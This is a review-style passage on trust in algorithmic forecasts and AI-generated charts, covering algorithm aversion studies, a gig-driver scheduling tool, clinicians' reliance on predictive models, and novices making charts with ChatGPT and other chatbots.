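Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, particularly after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named and tested this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well past business students had done, as a percentile of their class. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the results of their own forecasts for 15 students, the results of a model's forecasts, both or neither.

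Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

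This seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which participants relied more on the model after seeing a feedback screen. The difference may be due to the form of the feedback. That screen gave only overall percentages, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the error on every student. Percentile forecasts are almost never exactly right, so those participants saw errors almost every time. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

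Later studies confirm that algorithm aversion exists but suggest that it depends on the situation. Ortner (2024) studied people playing rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm. They often under-used the advice, especially after early errors, but their reliance could also grow. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, found aversion in two studies of 1,199 people and examined whether it depends on which method people regard as conventional. Explaining the model may not reliably reduce aversion. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, which owns lifestyle brands, that found people don't always trust a model more when they can see how it makes its recommendations.

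#### Adjusting the forecast instead

Dietvorst and colleagues' first study offered an all-or-nothing choice, whereas most visual analytics tools let users start from a forecast and change it. The same researchers proposed this as a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), writing in the subtitle that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them".

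In *Evaluating Forecasting, Knowledge, and Visual Analytics*, Lu, Steptoe and colleagues asked 40 students who had taken a course in machine learning, data mining or statistical forecasting to forecast the opening-weekend takings of four action films. The students used a tool that displayed a model's forecast with a 95% interval, the model's errors on recent films, seasonal patterns, the mood of Twitter posts, and similar films.

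Almost everyone changed the model's forecasts. The average change was 19%, and only 22 of the 160 final answers were within 5% of the model's. Participants' errors averaged 23.8% of the real takings, close to the model's 23.5%. With only four films, the study can't show whether the participants or the model did better, but it found no sign that trained users defer to a model they can see is imperfect, or that their adjustments improve on it.

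Half the students had also studied a 19-page guide to the film business that the researchers had written to help with these particular films. These students' errors averaged 25.3%, compared with 22.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they felt more successful at the task. Inviting experts to add their knowledge through an interface may therefore raise their confidence without improving the forecasts.

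The general claim that people trust models too much is hard to defend because of algorithm aversion. But overtrust may still be common, since the same person can show both tendencies. A nurse may accept a wrong prediction because she can't spot the error, then stop using the model when she finds out. In the earlier example, she judged 70% of patients correctly and the model 80%. A model that accurate has about a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 15 cases. If one mistake makes her abandon it, she will judge ten fewer patients correctly in every 100 than if she had followed it.

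### Gig drivers and a forecast of their earnings

Laboratory studies usually end within an hour, before participants face the consequences of a bad prediction. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) spent up to two weeks following people who had money at stake. They built a scheduling tool for gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food and groceries for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. Drivers entered the hours they were free and either a limit on their working time or an earnings target. The tool estimated their earnings for each hour of the week and recommended when to work.

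The estimates were simple averages of what drivers in the same city and on the same platforms had earned at that time of the week in August 2023. No machine learning was involved, although the researchers expect their findings to apply to models that use it. Fifty-one drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston took part, and each saw one of four designs:

- **Weekly:** average earnings for the whole week and for each hour.
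- **Daily:** average earnings for each day and each hour.
- **Range:** the weekly design with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure added, set so that a tenth of past earnings fell below the range and a tenth above it.
- **Hedged range:** the same ranges, with wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 5 before using the tool, after each of seven days of use, and at the end. The researchers counted a driver as relying on the tool if she planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey.

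| Design | Trust before use | Daily trust | Daily reliance | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Hedged range | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

The last three columns show statistical estimates for drivers whose earnings had disappointed them, so they allow comparisons between designs but not between stages of the study.

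Ranges raised drivers' trust at first, although Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite because a range makes possible errors visible. Similarly, a violin plot made a model seem more trustworthy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Hedged wording removed the drivers' gain in trust, but those who saw it were more likely to keep using the tool than those who saw the weekly design. A designer who only surveyed drivers before they started would therefore have chosen the plain range, even though more drivers kept using the tool with the daily or hedged design.

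The evidence for these differences between designs is weak. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and each measure allowed six comparisons between designs. The smallest p-value among them was 0.018, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The reliance measure also does not distinguish drivers who forgot a survey from those who gave up on the tool.

The evidence about drivers' daily experience is stronger. Reliance was 21 percentage points higher when drivers thought their earnings had matched or beaten the estimate (p = 0.003), even among drivers with the same level of trust. Trust had no clear relationship with reliance once the researchers accounted for this perception. They describe the result as an effect of perceived accuracy, but a driver who earned twice the estimate also counted as finding it accurate. The measure therefore can't show whether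 drivers responded to the estimate's accuracy or to earning at least as much as it predicted. Drivers who judge estimates in the second way will favour a tool that always underestimates their earnings.

Drivers' reactions also seemed to change over the week. On the first day, trust was about 0.4 points higher among drivers whose earnings had met the estimate than among those reporting a shortfall. The statistical results imply that this gap had closed by about the fifth day, because trust rose in the second group. These drivers may have learned that one slow day doesn't make an average wrong. But 18 of the 51 drivers left before completing all seven days, and if the most disappointed left first, average trust would have risen even if no individual driver's trust had changed.

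In interviews with seven of the drivers, three said that the first day or two had shaped their willingness to follow the schedule for the rest of the study. Three of the four who had seen ranges paid particular attention to the optimistic figure. One lost trust partly because he found it hard to believe that any driver could earn as little as the pessimistic figure. The range correctly showed how much past earnings had varied, but he took it as evidence against the tool.

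The study can't show whether anyone over-relied on the tool, because it has no standard for how much people should have relied on the estimates. It does suggest that a trust rating from a single session poorly predicts what people will do a week later.

### Clinicians who accepted wrong predictions

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes cases with more serious stakes. The article came out of the Dagstuhl seminar on visualization in biology and draws on the researchers' own projects.

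In 2025, Marai's group saw clinicians unconditionally trust the predictions of a visual analytics tool built around a "digital twin", a model that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment. The group knew that some of these predictions were incorrect. The same year, another member of the seminar group saw physicians trust a tool that outlines the colon in medical scans. Its developers had tested it on images from only three machines, and the physicians probably didn't know how limited that sample was.

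Other cases are less clearly over-reliance. Clinicians, patients and families consult the group's public tools for predicting head and neck cancer outcomes. The team's clinicians attribute this to the models' validation on data from several international centres, which is a good reason to trust a model. The researchers admit to using a cell-detection model without checking how well it had been validated, because it did what they needed. Several organizations wanted another of the group's models months before its validation was complete.

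These are case studies. The article doesn't report how many clinicians were involved, how many predictions they saw, or what they would have decided without the model, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't report whether any patient received worse treatment as a result. But in the digital-twin case, unlike in most observations from practice, the observers knew that some of the predictions were wrong.

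#### Explanations for people who don't want them

From such cases, Marai and colleagues argue that the usual remedy, interactive explanation tools, does not suit most of the people who later use a model, because they just want the result. The tools suit model builders, experts who help with development, and early adopters, who want to know how a model works and are willing to explore it. The digital twin, for example, came with a gallery of similar patients, which closely reflected how the model worked. The gallery was a favourite of the people who had helped to build the tool, but broader audiences neither used it nor saw its value.

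The researchers compare this lack of interest with people's attitude to spam filters, which most people never investigate, even when a filter fails. The comparison makes the lack of interest understandable, but indifference to a spam filter is reasonable because a misfiled email is easy to fix and usually easy to notice. A clinician may never discover that a treatment prediction was wrong, so the same indifference could be dangerous in a clinic.

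Their account also fits the heartbeat study by Suresh and colleagues, in which doctors accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar past cases. Those doctors were thinking aloud in front of researchers, and the similar cases were already on the screen. In practice, the gallery of similar cases may fail just because users don't look at it.

Marai and colleagues therefore want tools to show a model's limits without requiring a click. In their research agenda, they call for displays that reveal gaps in the training data, signal known failures, compare performance on training and test data, and warn when performance declines after deployment. In their example from the digital twin, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports a recommendation, and a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, appears beside the model's own to make the clinician pause.

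This second prediction could also reassure clinicians too much. The digital twin draws on groups of similar patients, so the two predictions may agree because they share the same gaps. The article doesn't report testing whether either feature changes decisions. It also doesn't resolve how the warnings can interrupt people enough to make them think without getting in the way of their work. The designers tried plain text, which resembled the legal disclaimers that people ignore, and more prominent markers, which obscured the prediction.

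### When the model also makes the chart

A chatbot can now choose the analysis, write the code, draw the chart and explain it. In the studies so far, a programmer designed the charts in advance, so users could hope that a mistake in the model had not affected the rest of the display.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data science or chart design work with ChatGPT. Each completed three tasks using data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better, and then wrote three to five insights per task. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 hard to use, often because of overlapping marks, inappropriate axes or repeated colours. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 charts as a problem, although it often suggested optional improvements.

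Participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. Several trusted ChatGPT because it did what they asked or because the charts looked clear. Others voiced doubts, but the researchers found only three attempts to check the data or the calculations, for example by asking for an equation, though they may have missed people who checked a chart silently. Participants often couldn't fix the problems they did notice. Of their 16 attempts to remove clutter from a chart, 11 failed.

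The written insights were better than these figures might suggest. Eleven were factually wrong, or roughly 4% to 6% of the total if everyone wrote the requested number. Ten of the 11 came from people misreading charts with design problems, and participants had not copied any of them from ChatGPT. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether participants would have made fewer mistakes with ordinary software.

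Two participants received line charts of film budgets and takings that were nearly identical otherwise but showed opposite trends. One chart used the average for each year and the other used the total. For example, if studios release 10 films with an average budget of $50 million one year and 20 films averaging $40 million the next, the total rises from $500 million to $800 million while the average falls. Both charts would be correct, but a user who doesn't know that ChatGPT chose between the average and the total has no reason to ask about it.

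The researchers also gave the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT had produced four unusable charts, while these two models produced none, and their charts had fewer design flaws. But Claude's charts sometimes left out data without notice, and one empty chart came with a description of a strong downward slope. Newer models will change these error rates, but more polished charts can also make users less likely to suspect hidden choices.

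#### Evidence from the same source as the claim

When a chatbot makes both the claim and the chart, the chart is no longer independent evidence for the claim. Suppose the hospital planner asks a chatbot whether patients are staying longer. The chatbot drops everyone without a discharge date, including patients who are still in hospital after several weeks. The chart and the text both then show stays getting shorter. The planner will find no discrepancy between them, however carefully she looks, because both come from the same incomplete data. Comparing them can reveal a sentence that misdescribes the chart, but not a mistake made before the chart was drawn.

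Lee and colleagues recommend that tools display important choices, such as using averages or excluding cases, beside the part of the chart they affect. They also suggest showing figures calculated from the original data, separately from the chart. If these figures disagree with the chart, the user knows to investigate, but even if they agree, both could be wrong, for instance because the original records are wrong. The researchers have not yet tested whether novices would use such checks.

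#### When people bother to check

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study with the same first author, tested a way for people to check a chatbot's answers. Its prototype adds a document map to a workplace chatbot. The map groups a company's files, emails and messages by topic, shows each item as a dot, and highlights those the chatbot retrieved for its answer. Fourteen people who already used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant, answered questions about an invented company with about 10,000 documents, first with a plain chatbot and then with the map added.

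When people using the plain chatbot found an answer too generic, they tried to test it by repeating or rewording the question to see whether the answer changed. This took a lot of time and seldom helped. With the map, they could see that a question about marketing had missed a whole group of marketing documents, and they could drag the right group into the chat.

Participants were less likely to check an answer when the question felt simple, but their sense of what was simple varied and was often wrong. "Who is Liam Johnson?" sounds simple, but the company had several employees of that name and the chatbot merged them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants (95% interval about 45% to 88%) noticed this kind of error when they looked at the files, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many noticed it with the plain chatbot. Everyone also used the map second, so practice may have helped.

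The researchers kept the map permanently visible because people often don't realise that an answer needs checking. Marai and colleagues make a similar argument about clinicians. But seeing the map didn't settle what people should believe, because a language model had also written its topic labels and summaries. Some participants distrusted the summaries and wanted to go straight to the relevant file. They were right to want this for the question about Liam Johnson, because the original records still listed the employees separately.
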